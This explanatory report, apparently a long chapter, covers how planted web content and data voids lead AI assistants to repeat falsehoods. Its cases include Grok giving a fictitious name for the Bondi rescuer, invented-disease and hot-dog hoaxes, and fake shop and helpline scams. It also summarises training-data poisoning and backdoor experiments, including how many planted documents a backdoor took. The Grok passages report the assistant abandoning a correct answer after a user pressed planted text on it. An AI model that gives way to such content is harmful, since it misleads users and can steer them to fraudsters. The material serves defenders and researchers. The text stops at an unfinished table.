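A data void can last for years in a small language. After an attack or a disaster, it may close within hours, but many people ask questions in that time. Breaking-news claims did best in the 56-claim experiment, with 3.57 times the average odds of success, but the experiment didn't test the first hours of an emergency. Reporters documented what one AI assistant did in the first hours after the Bondi Beach attack of December 2025.

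### The false hero of Bondi Beach

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen opened fire on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. They killed 15 people and wounded 40, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *The Bondi Attack*. A bystander named Ahmed al-Ahmed ran at one of the gunmen and disarmed him, and a video of the struggle spread around the world.

That same day, someone anonymously registered a web address resembling that of The Daily Aus, a real Australian news outlet. An article on the new site credited the rescue to Edward Crabtree, a fictitious 43-year-old IT professional. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, later repeated the name.

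Most of the times below come from Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025), which republished reporting by the news site Crikey, and from Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes*. Atkinson's *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* (2025) gives the time police say the attack began. The earliest formal fact check with a known time is Schenk's *FAKE Site Said IT Professional 'Edward Crabtree' Disarmed Bondi Beach Shooter* (2025).

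| Sydney time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6.40pm Sunday | The attack begins | Atkinson |
| About 6.45pm | Al-Ahmed disarms a gunman | Indicator |
| About 7.45pm | Footage of him circulates on X | Indicator |
| 9.46pm or earlier | The false article appears on X | Startup Daily |
| About 11pm | The broadcaster 7News has named al-Ahmed, and experts have called the site fake | Indicator |
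| 12.20am Monday | The analyst Nathan Ruser warns about the Crabtree story on X | Startup Daily |
| 12.25am | Grok first names Crabtree as the hero | Startup Daily |
| About 1.30am | Grok starts to waver, and later calls the story fake | Startup Daily |
| 4am | Grok still sometimes names Crabtree | Startup Daily |
| 9.11am or earlier | A fact-checking site publishes a correction | Schenk |

The question of who disarmed the gunman was a data void for a little over three hours, from when the footage spread until about 11pm. The false article reached X about two hours into the void. But Grok's first known error came nearly an hour and a half after the void ended, so a lack of reliable reports can't fully explain the error.

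Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* offers a better explanation. When a user asked for the hero's real name, Grok correctly answered al-Ahmed. A second user then gave it the contents of the false article, and Grok switched to Crabtree. Misbar's *How Grok and Social Media Fueled Misinformation After Bondi Beach Attack* (2025) describes a similar exchange, in which Grok abandoned a correct answer after a user insisted on the name Crabtree and accused the broadcaster ABC of pushing an agenda. In both cases a user gave Grok the planted content directly, so it didn't have to appear in search results first.

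Grok also gave the false name to people who had not pressed for it. Information Age found that Grok had told a confused user the hero was Crabtree, and had mentioned Crabtree to someone asking about a children's book.

The invented name also created a second void. One X user claimed that the hero was really Edward Crabtree, then asked Grok who Edward Crabtree was. News reports identified al-Ahmed as the man who disarmed the gunman, but reporters had no reason to mention Crabtree. In the first hours, most search results for the name probably came from the hoax or from people repeating it. The second void had also closed, at least on Google News, by the time Schenk searched there for the name together with "Bondi" and found fact checks, stories about al-Ahmed and a report on Grok's mistake.

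The hoax succeeded despite being careless. The article dated the attack to Saturday afternoon, a day early, and reported that the prime minister visited Crabtree in hospital on Sunday morning, hours before the real shooting. It also described Crabtree as pinning the gunman to the ground, but the video shows the gunman walking away. An assistant that compared the article with a police statement could have rejected it.

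How much harm Grok did is uncertain. Crikey's reporter doubted that its false answers had travelled far, because most people who asked seemed to want support for what they already believed. Human users spread the name Crabtree without Grok's help. DW's *Fake news spreads after Bondi Beach shooting* (2025) found a post with more than 80,000 views that paired the name with al-Ahmed's real age and occupation.

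Some of Grok's other mistakes that night had no known planted source. AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reports that Grok described the video of al-Ahmed as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree and identified a photo of him as an Israeli hostage. An assistant's error rate on breaking news therefore overstates how often manipulators succeed. This case involves only one chatbot, on a platform where the false posts were already circulating, so we can't infer from it how ChatGPT or Gemini would have done.

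### What rumour research adds

Forecasters cannot measure prior coverage of an event that has not happened, but crisis informatics offers a partial substitute. *ElectionRumors2022* (2024) describes this field as the study of how people use the internet to understand and react to a crisis as it unfolds. If similar emergencies raise similar questions and rumours, forecasters can use past emergencies to prepare for the next one.

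The field draws on a much older rule. In 1946 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that the amount of rumour in circulation depends on how much a subject matters to the people concerned and how ambiguous the evidence is:

amount of rumour ∝ importance × ambiguity

Because importance and ambiguity are multiplied, a rumour needs both. Hardly anything is known about daily life in Harrold-Oklaunion, but few people care. A certified election result matters to millions but leaves little ambiguity. In the hours after a mass shooting, importance and ambiguity are both high. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2015) cites two exceptions to the rule, later studies in which the less important rumours spread more.

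Importance roughly corresponds to how many people will ask an assistant about the event, and ambiguity to a lack of prior coverage. The rule leaves out whether anyone will plant content and whether an assistant will use it. It also fits the later part of the Bondi night badly, because the rumour kept spreading after 11pm, when the evidence was much less ambiguous.

Distrust helps explain why. *Rumors Have Rules*, an article by Emma Spiro and Kate Starbird in Issues in Science and Technology, cites sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani's 1966 argument that informal communication surges when timely official information is missing. People who distrust the official source may respond as if the information were missing. The user who accused ABC of having an agenda knew what ABC had reported and rejected it. According to Indicator, many of those who disputed al-Ahmed's identity were challenging the idea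 that a Muslim immigrant was the hero.

Starbird and colleagues see rumours as a by-product of collective sensemaking, in which people try to explain events together from scraps of information. *Misleading Ourselves* (2024) explains that, on this view, a rumour is defined by its unofficial source and can turn out to be true. One example of collective sensemaking began in 1954, when residents of Bellingham, Washington, noticed small pits in their car windshields. Within a week people around Seattle, 90 miles away, were finding them too, and some blamed fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. Nobody had planted the story, and people were finding pits because they were looking closely at their windshields for the first time.

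AI assistants now supply some of the fragmentary information that circulates in the first hours of a crisis. On X, users who doubted al-Ahmed replied to posts praising him by asking Grok about Crabtree, which gave them an answer they could show to others. AFP describes users sharing a Grok reply that wrongly called a photo of a bloodied survivor "staged" or "fake". Because these replies are public, another assistant could later retrieve them as if they were independent evidence.

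### Which factors are visible in advance

*10 Factors That Shape a Rumor's Capacity for Online Virality* (Starbird, Caulfield and colleagues, 2022), published seven weeks before the US midterm elections, turned this research into a checklist. For seven of the ten factors, it gives questions that an election official can answer before any rumour exists. The other three require a specific rumour. The middle column below condenses the questions, and the right-hand column applies the same factors to a sudden attack such as the one at Bondi.

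| Factor | Before an election | Before a sudden attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Will results take a long time? | Names and death tolls will be missing at first |
| Diminished trust | Have officials made criticised errors? | Known distrust of police and the press |
| Significance | Is an important race likely to be close? | Unknown until it happens |
| Familiarity | Which procedures have drawn rumours before? | Earlier attacks drew claims of staging |
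| Compelling "evidence" | What could people photograph? | Bystander video is likely, its content unknown |
| Emotional appeal | Whom might people cast as villains? | Likely targets of hostility, such as religious minorities |
| Participation | Can people collect "evidence" themselves? | People will search for names and faces |
| Novelty | Not visible | Not visible |
| Origin and spread in the network | Not visible | Not visible |
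| Coordinated amplification | Not visible | Not visible |

An official can therefore judge most of the conditions for a rumour in advance, but cannot predict who will start it or whether influential accounts will share it. The Bondi hoax depended heavily on both.

The checklist has no weights and produces no score, so two officials could answer every question alike and still disagree about the risk. Its published examples also rely on hindsight. Spiro and Starbird apply it to the windshield panic and to COVID-19, and slides hosted by the National Academies rate uncertainty during the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill as "extremely high". All three events were already famous for their rumours. A proper test would rate many events as they began, including some that went on to produce few rumours, and then check whether the ratings were right.

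Starbird and colleagues also designed the checklist to predict what people will share, not what an assistant will repeat. Familiarity may make people more likely to share a rumour but an assistant less likely to repeat it. People find a rumour more plausible if they have heard something like it before, but fact-checkers have often already answered familiar rumours, which gives an assistant something reliable to retrieve. The claim about 5G towers that failed in the 56-claim experiment may be an example.

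### How assistants do on fresh news

Audits of AI assistants on recent news seem to disagree, largely because some ask questions that reporters have already answered and others don't.

Assistants have become good at answering questions about news that has already been reported. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reports. The best systems got more than 90% of multiple-choice questions right, often within hours of publication, but their accuracy fell by 11% to 13% when they had to write the answer themselves. All six did worst on questions from the BBC's Hindi service, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other services. Every question came from a published BBC story, so the audit doesn't cover the hours before anyone has reported a reliable answer.

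The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact came closer to testing chatbots in those hours. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutrally worded questions about false claims just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards.

Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 before it published its corrections and six after. Five of those six had persisted and one was new. In the new one, Grok corrected its earlier false attribution of a remark to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but denied that he was the mayor. The drop suggests that publishing a correction helps, and some of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles. But other outlets may also have debunked the claims in the meantime, and Full Fact did not publish the total number of questions, so nobody can calculate an error rate.

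In 27 of the 33 entries from before publication, an assistant misjudged an image or a video, such as a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane, so most of these errors have little to do with missing text. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image files, and that Full Fact had used a developer channel rather than the ordinary ChatGPT. Google similarly complained about outdated models, and reported that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. Full Fact had published its articles by then, so the retest can't show how Gemini would have answered before publication.

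Two older audits found problems at higher rates, though the models they tested are now out of date. In the larger audit, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries checked more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found problems in 45%, according to BroBible's *Largest Study Of Its Kind Finds AI Assistants Get The News Wrong*. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) quotes the broadcasters' conclusion that assistants "particularly struggle with fast-moving stories". Many of the mistakes were outdated information. DW reported that one assistant named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him. Better searching should fix outdated answers, which are a different problem from planted ones.

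NewsGuard (2025) instead tested ten chatbots on false claims in the news. The chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard's analysts choose claims they can already prove false, so this audit also leaves out the period when nobody knows whether a claim is true.

An audit of that period would have to begin within minutes of an event and repeat the same questions every hour. In the Bondi case, someone who checked Grok only once, at two in the morning, might well have concluded that it had corrected itself, but it was still repeating the false name at four. The audit would also need to record what reliable outlets had published by each hour, so that "nobody knows yet" could count as correct when that was true.

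### Events with a date

Elections, debates, summits and court rulings give defenders time to prepare. The candidates and procedures are known, so a defender can ask an assistant likely questions weeks ahead and see which ones lack a good answer. Researchers already prepare for such events. Pulitzer Center's *The Rumor Clinic* (2024) describes Starbird and about a dozen colleagues planning their work hours before the presidential debate between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump.

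Election rumours also recur. Prochaska, Bayar and colleagues (2026), in *New Election, Same Old Story*, sorted 568 rumours from the 2020 and 2022 US elections by trope, or recurring story element, such as "found" ballots, hacked machines and white vans. In Detroit in 2020, a video of a man unloading a black case outside a vote-counting centre led to claims that someone was smuggling in ballots. The case held a news crew's camera equipment. Versions of the "suitcases of ballots" story returned in 2022, in 2024 and in the early primaries of 2026.

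Prochaska and colleagues propose that these rumours have a grammar, in which an actor does something involving an object. About 70% of the rumours (397 of 568) had all three parts. That figure is weaker evidence of predictability than it appears, since most accusations involve somebody doing something. The method may also have favoured the result, because the researchers worked mainly from summaries by a language model they had instructed to focus on the actors, claims and actions in each rumour.

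The specific tropes are more useful to a forecaster. Rumours about suspicious containers, for instance, tend to share elements with those about late-night deliveries and sudden jumps in the vote count. A defender can turn each cluster into a question, such as why a candidate's total might jump overnight, and test it before election day. Prochaska and colleagues argue that their framework can help anticipate new rumours, but they built it from both elections together and so did not test it on an unseen one. They could run that test with the same data by listing the tropes from 2020 alone and counting how many of the 2022 rumours the list covers.

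Gaps in the available information may remain even when an event is scheduled. In a study by the company Forum AI, nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated falsehoods about Australia's May 2025 election 16.6% of the time. The two rates measure different things, and neither study included a comparable set of sudden events, so it is unknown whether assistants do better on scheduled ones.

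### Events without one

For a shooting, an explosion or a plane crash, a forecaster can predict only the type of question people will ask: who did it, how many died and why. Even the answers to these questions can be hard to mark right or wrong in the first days. After the Bondi shooting, DW reported at least 16 dead while other outlets reported 15, possibly because the higher count included a gunman who died at the scene. Reports of the number injured ranged from 29 to 42.

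Even people who knew the attacker's name could identify the wrong man. A Sydney man shared the younger gunman's first and last names, and his photograph circulated as the killer's. A defender who checked only whether assistants gave the right name would have missed that error.

Other rumours about the Bondi attack closely resembled those that followed earlier attacks. EBU's *The Bondi Beach terror attack*, a joint fact check by European broadcasters, lists claims that the attack was a "false flag", staged to blame others. As after Sandy Hook, people also accused survivors of being "crisis actors". Spiro and Starbird suggest using such precedents to prepare. After the toxic train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, they pointed to past oil spills and chemical accidents as a guide to the rumours that might follow.

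The usual list of questions, "who did it, how many died and why", does not include who disarmed the gunman, which Grok got wrong. That question became important only when the footage spread at about 7.45pm, leaving two hours before the false article reached X. A list drawn up in advance therefore has to grow during the event, as people ask about new videos and names.

A few rumours about sudden events are predictable enough to answer in advance. After the Bondi shooting, X users claimed that Google searches for one gunman's name had surged before the attack, as though someone had known about it. The name began trending in Australia about 75 minutes after the first reports of shooting, but Google Trends shows times in the viewer's own time zone, so people abroad misread the chart. EBU notes that similar claims appear after many major incidents. The time-zone explanation applies each time,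 whoever the attacker is, so a defender can check now whether assistants give it.

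## Little-known companies, invented people and a fake disease

Reporters usually fill the data void around a shooting within hours. Few will ever write about a small shoe brand or a local accountant, so data voids around long-tail entities (people, companies, products and places that little has been written about) can last for years. These voids also attract fraudsters, who want payment details rather than votes or public sympathy.

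### What a model does when it knows little

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM-176B, a large open model from 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly with around ten such documents, and more than 55% with around 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a smaller model with and without some of them. Removing the documents lowered the model's accuracy on the corresponding questions.

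*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) ranked subjects by their Wikipedia page views. Larger models did better on popular subjects but improved little on the most obscure ones. Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects, but on some popular ones it led a model to abandon a correct answer. The paper therefore proposed that a model should search only when a subject's popularity falls below a threshold. This makes sense if the retrieved pages are reliable, but it also makes the model depend most on search for obscure subjects, where a manipulator has the least competition.

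Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) put a number on this reliance in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*. For a given question about an entity, they defined the model's susceptibility as:

susceptibility = H(answer) − H(answer | text)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the model's answer when we don't know which text it has read, and the second is the average uncertainty left once we know. Suppose a model is equally likely to read either of two pages about a company, one calling it honest and the other calling it a fraud. If the model always repeats the page it was given, susceptibility is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If it follows the page 90% of the time, susceptibility is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and if it gives the same answer whatever it reads, susceptibility is zero. Du and colleagues found lower susceptibility for entities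 that the models were likely to know well.

All three studies used models that are now obsolete. According to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*, University of Toronto professor Nick Koudas says unverified search results also easily sway newer assistants on subjects where they lack expertise.

A 2026 test by the marketing agency Fractl suggests this is still true of most models but not all. ConsumerAffairs reports that the researchers put a made-up company alongside five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of the nine models recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs, and two did so less often or with caveats. Only the newest, Claude Fable 5, consistently called the company unverifiable and explained why it was leaving it out.

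The simulated search results always showed models the fake company, so the test measured only what happens after retrieval. On the live web, assistants had to find Liu and colleagues' invented keyboard among real ones, and most never cited it. Fractl also sells publicity, so it has an interest in showing that a web mention can get a company recommended.

Claude Fable 5's caution could hurt real companies, since a genuine start-up with no reviews may look exactly like an invented one. In a second Fractl study of 11,573 AI answers across 15 industries, 85% of recommendations went to brands outside their industry's top five. Many of those brands are presumably well documented, but an assistant that rejected every name it couldn't confirm would leave out some honest small firms.

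### A hot-dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page ranking technology journalists as hot-dog eaters on his personal website, which gets little traffic. He put himself first, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. The rest of the list mixed made-up reporters with real ones who had agreed to take part. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the page's claims, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

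Germain also invented several traffic officers famous for hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for them during the conversation, Google's AI summary described a sergeant in Portland and an officer in Miami, neither of whom exists.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take the title by writing about a later contest in Paris, but an assistant still named Germain as the champion. Germain thinks the main reason was that other pages now mentioned his claim, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, an article debunking the first false claim helped prevent the second from replacing it. This is a single anecdote, told partly as a joke, but it is a reason not to treat every page that mentions a claim as support for it.

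The false title did not last. Gizmodo later found that Google's AI summary no longer named any prominent technology journalists as competitive hot dog eaters. After follow-up questions, it mentioned a "misinformation case" but didn't link to Germain's page or the BBC article. ChatGPT had apparently stopped repeating the claim too. A small business can't count on that much publicity when a false claim is made about it.

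Germain ran the experiment because companies do the same thing in earnest. He found health answers that drew on a fake study a company had posted online to promote a medical product, and financial answers that drew on sponsored content. He also cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it relied on a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. Much of that material is ordinary advertising and may be accurate, but an advertisement may be the only detailed page about a little-known product.

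### The disease that reached a medical journal

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how text on the web ends up in AI answers. She invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turned the eyelids pink. Her team consulted doctors and patients to make the experiment as harmless as possible. Starting in early 2024, they published two blog posts and two preprints (research papers posted before peer review), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in Nature by Chris Stokel-Walker.

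Anyone who read the preprints would have noticed the joke. The name of the lead author of one, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), translates as "lying loser". Its trial recruited "fifty made-up individuals" and found the strongest effect in skin types Q and Z, although the scale runs from I to VI. The trial's "blue" light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red. The funding came from a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*.

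*Bixonimania* lists three references with the disease in their titles, two of them dated 2023, before the team had published anything about it. A forecaster who estimated prior coverage by counting references would have found what looked like a small research literature.

#### How the assistants picked it up

In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as an intriguing and relatively rare condition, and Gemini blamed it on too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. The preprint server posted *Bixonimania* only on 6 May, so these answers must have had another source, perhaps the blog posts. Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result to training data, but retrieval more likely explains answers that appeared so soon after the first posts.

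Some of the answers are also weak evidence that the planted content had any effect. When a user asks about bixonimania by name, a chatbot may make up a plausible definition without drawing on that content. This explanation is less plausible for the answers to people who described discoloured eyelids without mentioning the disease.

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes how such a conversation went. The chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It raised bixonimania only after she had ruled out other conditions and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. So the large medical literature on sore eyes protected people who asked an ordinary question, but not once the question became so narrow that hardly anything except the planted pages matched it.

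This matters for testing. A defender who asked an assistant only about itchy eyes would have concluded that the topic was safe.

#### How it reached a journal

In November 2024 the journal Cureus published Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra's *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*. The three dermatologists had examined 250 patients in India with periorbital melanosis, the medical name for dark circles around the eyes, and found that more severe cases were associated with more screen time. In discussing that result, they described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cited a source.

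Dark circles are an unusual kind of data void because many people were asking about them and selling treatments, but few had studied the causes. Banchhor and colleagues contrast roughly 100 indexed research articles on the subject with 150 million search results about treatments. A paper that tied the condition to screens would have been useful to anyone trying to explain a link with screen time.

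Osmanovic Thunström suspects that academics increasingly cite papers they have not read, partly because they rely on AI to find references, but there is no evidence showing whether that happened here. She also says that the assistants treated bixonimania as more credible after a peer-reviewed journal mentioned it, although she gives no counts from before and after. If she is right, the journal's mention looked like independent confirmation, even though its claim, the blog posts and the preprints all traced back to one team.

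*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that the journal retracted the article after the hoax came to light. Preprints.org withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April 2026 for "fabricated and non-authentic content", 23 months after posting it. A Wikipedia page now explains the hoax, so there is a reliable answer for anyone who looks up the disease.

### Shops that aren't the brand's

Unlike Osmanovic Thunström and Germain, the people behind risky shopping sites have something to sell. Podqi tested three assistants on 151 brands and found such sites in 4% to 15% of their answers. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Podqi ran the test in two rounds in September 2026 and collected 6,795 answers.

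Risky sites appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones. This fits the research on long-tail knowledge, but it could also be because large companies can pay people to find fake shops and have them taken down, or because many more pages link to their official sites. Podqi's figures can't separate these effects from the effect of the models' knowledge.

The twofold gap between small and famous brands is also not much larger than the change over time. Between the two September rounds, the share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% to 7%, so a small brand tested in the second round could have looked about as safe as a famous one tested in the first.

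Nor does the test say much about any single brand. If Podqi divided its questions evenly, each assistant gave 15 answers per brand. Suppose the true rate for a brand is 9%, the average across the whole test, and that the answers are independent. The chance that all 15 answers are clean is then:

(1 − 0.09)¹⁵ ≈ 0.24

About one in four such brands would have a perfect record on a given assistant, so a company checking its own name would need many more answers before it could trust that result.

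The type of question also mattered. Questions about international delivery and regional websites produced risky sites in 16% of answers. When a brand had no regional shop, the assistants sometimes made one up. In one answer, Perplexity called an unrelated website the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for the goods. Stüssy is too well known to be a long-tail entity, but a question about its shop in a particular country can still be a data void, because companies seldom list the countries where they have no shop.

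Podqi sells protection against counterfeits, so a high rate is good for its business. Its broad definition of a risky site included abandoned web addresses, which fraudsters can't use to take money until they acquire them. Podqi also counted answers that warned the user. It used its own questions, and the test did not measure how many shoppers follow such links or lose money.

#### When the real shop disappears

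A well-known company can become exposed when it closes. After Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and bag retailer, stopped operating as an independent business, fraudsters built convincing copies of its website, according to Android Authority. Ask Silver, a service that checks websites for scams, found links to the copies in ChatGPT's shopping results. TechSpot reports that the fake shops accepted orders, delivered nothing and stole the buyers' payment details.

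The brand still had decades of coverage and customers looking for it, but it no longer had an official seller, whose website would have been the obvious answer to where to buy the bags. Defenders can predict this kind of exposure because companies announce closures and takeovers. But a brand can be exposed without a closure. Ask Silver also found copies of the website of Dunelm, a home furnishings retailer. Ask Silver's researchers suspect that fraudsters are deliberately targeting the models, though a convincing copy might also turn up in a search without any special effort.

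### Phone numbers

Vigilance Security found false contact details for companies in AI answers in September 2026. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes how ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search sent people to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks, including one that posed as Lufthansa. Aurascape, which sells security for AI systems, had earlier reported scammers' numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI summaries, according to Gizmodo. Security companies benefit when people worry about such scams, and a collection of examples shows that false numbers can appear in AI answers but not how often they do.

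These cases fit the long-tail explanation badly. Lufthansa is well known, and so is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, whose customers were also given a fake number. TechSpot's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* notes that Royal Caribbean displays its real number on its website, in its app and on its invoices.

The Indian food delivery company Swiggy went further by stating on its website that it has no customer service phone line and warning customers about fake numbers. Any customer service number in an AI answer is therefore false. Yet when Tech Edition (2025) checked Google's AI Mode, it produced an answer that described Swiggy as "primarily" resolving problems in its app but also listed phone numbers. A 65-year-old man had lost more than $3,000 after searching Google for Swiggy's call centre, although he may have used an ordinary search without AI.

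One possible reason is that a company states its number, or says it has none, mostly on its own pages, while a false number can appear on many unrelated sites. An assistant that looks for agreement between sources may then prefer the false one. Security experts quoted by TechSpot point out that Google already holds databases of verified business information and could prioritize them. If they are right, assistants need a way to identify which source has authority over the fact, and publishing more pages would do little good.

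Taking a false number offline doesn't immediately remove it from AI answers either. OpenAI told TechSpot that some of the pages with the fake cruise number had gone offline, but that its systems can take time to reflect such changes. Liu and colleagues saw the same delay when they deleted the articles they had planted.

### What the frauds have in common with the hoaxes

| Case | What people asked | Reliable answer at the time | Who stood to profit |
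|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-dog title | Which technology reporter eats the most? | None | Nobody |
| Bixonimania | Could blue light explain my pink eyelids? | None on the invented disease | Nobody |
| Russell & Bromley | Where can I buy the bags? | The independent retailer had gone | Fraudsters |
| Swiggy | What is the helpline number? | A notice that there isn't one | Fraudsters |
| Royal Caribbean | What is the customer service number? | The real number | Fraudsters |

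Every case involved a specific question that few independent sources answered. In the last two rows, however, the company itself had published a correct answer, so obscurity explains the hoaxes better than it explains the phone scams. In the scams, unlike the hoaxes, the person asking is about to pay someone or hand over account details.

That changes which topics are worth attacking. A propagandist needs a large audience, whereas a fraudster may need only one caller. As a rough calculation:

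expected takings = (questions asked) × (share of answers with the false number) × (share of those users who are defrauded) × (average loss)

As a made-up example, if people ask an assistant 10,000 questions, 1% of the answers contain a false number, one in every 100 people who see it becomes a victim, and each victim loses $3,000, the attacker makes $3,000. A defender who asked the assistant the same question 15 times would have an 86% chance of never seeing the false number. An attack can therefore make money at a rate too low for most audits to catch, and on a topic that would rank near the bottom by audience size.

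A forecaster should also weight questions by how much harm a wrong answer could do. A wrong answer to ten people looking for a bank's helpline may do more harm than a wrong answer to 10,000 people asking about hot dogs.

Assistants that make purchases themselves could increase these losses, because the buyer no longer sees the shop before paying. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), nine models went on 6,156 Christmas shopping runs and fell for an obviously fake deal in 37% of them. Claude Opus was the only model that always avoided it, and in Fractl's test, too, one model resisted something that most of the others accepted. Manic's test involved a bad offer rather than an obscure seller, so the 37% doesn't measure how often small brands lose customers to impostors.

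## Planted documents in training data

Most of the cases so far involve pages that an assistant retrieves, but planted documents can also change what a model learns in training. In the best-known poisoning experiment, adding more clean text gave almost no protection, although prior coverage of a topic should help in training too, since the model can learn the right answer from reliable documents.

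### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many planted documents it takes to change a model. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used a standard ratio of about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or double the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the text and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

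The documents taught a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until it saw the phrase, then produce gibberish. The researchers measured the change in perplexity, or how unpredictable the text was, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

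The backdoor failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the effect did not weaken even though their share fell about twentyfold.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For the largest model in this study, that would have meant:

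0.001 × 260 billion tokens = 260 million tokens ≈ 155,000 documents

Larger training sets don't protect models if attackers need to plant only a constant number of documents. They would make attacks impractical if attackers needed a constant percentage of the data. Larger training sets also include more places where someone could plant a document. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may be why the extra clean text did not dilute the effect of the planted documents.

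Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The models learned to produce gibberish rather than false claims about a topic. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. More complex behaviour seems to take far more documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), 250 documents had no effect on two small models. With 50,000, the larger model produced the unwanted behaviour in about 5% of attempts and the smaller in almost none.

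A more basic problem for forecasters is that the trigger was a data void. Presumably no other document contained it, so the planted documents made up all of its coverage, however much text about football or chemistry was in the training data. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of unrelated text but did not vary the amount of text that competed with the planted documents.

### Two hypotheses

Suppose someone plants 250 false documents about an obscure drug with 50 reliable documents, and another 250 about a famous drug with 500,000. The false share of coverage is:

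Obscure drug: 250 / (250 + 50) ≈ 83%

Famous drug: 250 / (250 + 500,000) ≈ 0.05%

| | Obscure drug | Famous drug |
|---|---|---|
| If the number of false documents matters | Exposed | Equally exposed |
| If their share of coverage matters | Highly exposed | Barely exposed |

If only the number of planted documents matters, prior coverage can't help defenders rank topics for this kind of attack, and they would have to consider who might attack a topic, how many people ask about it and how much harm a false answer could do. If what matters is the planted documents' share of all documents on a topic, defenders could rank topics by how sparse their coverage is, for training as well as for retrieval. An attacker would then need 2.5 million false documents to reach the same 83% share for the famous drug as for the obscure one.

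A model may need to see some minimum number of planted documents before it learns anything from them, and reliable documents may then compete with the planted ones. The failure with 100 planted documents suggests there is a minimum, because those documents also had no reliable ones competing with them.

A direct test would plant the same number of false documents each time and vary the number of true documents about the same fact. None of the experiments below did exactly this, but several came close.

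### Experiments with false facts

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text. They replaced 0.001% of its tokens with medical misinformation, and models trained on the altered text were more likely to spread medical errors. These models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

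The 0.001% is a share of all the training text, not of the text on any one topic. Alber and colleagues found that, of the medical concepts they counted in The Pile, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, while the names of specific medications were among the rarest. The same amount of false text would therefore make up a much larger share of the training text about a rarely mentioned drug than of the text about depression.

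In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) gave small Qwen models further training on text about 52 facts, such as the capital of France, and varied how much of the text was false.

| False share of the statements | Answers that matched the falsehood |
|---|---|
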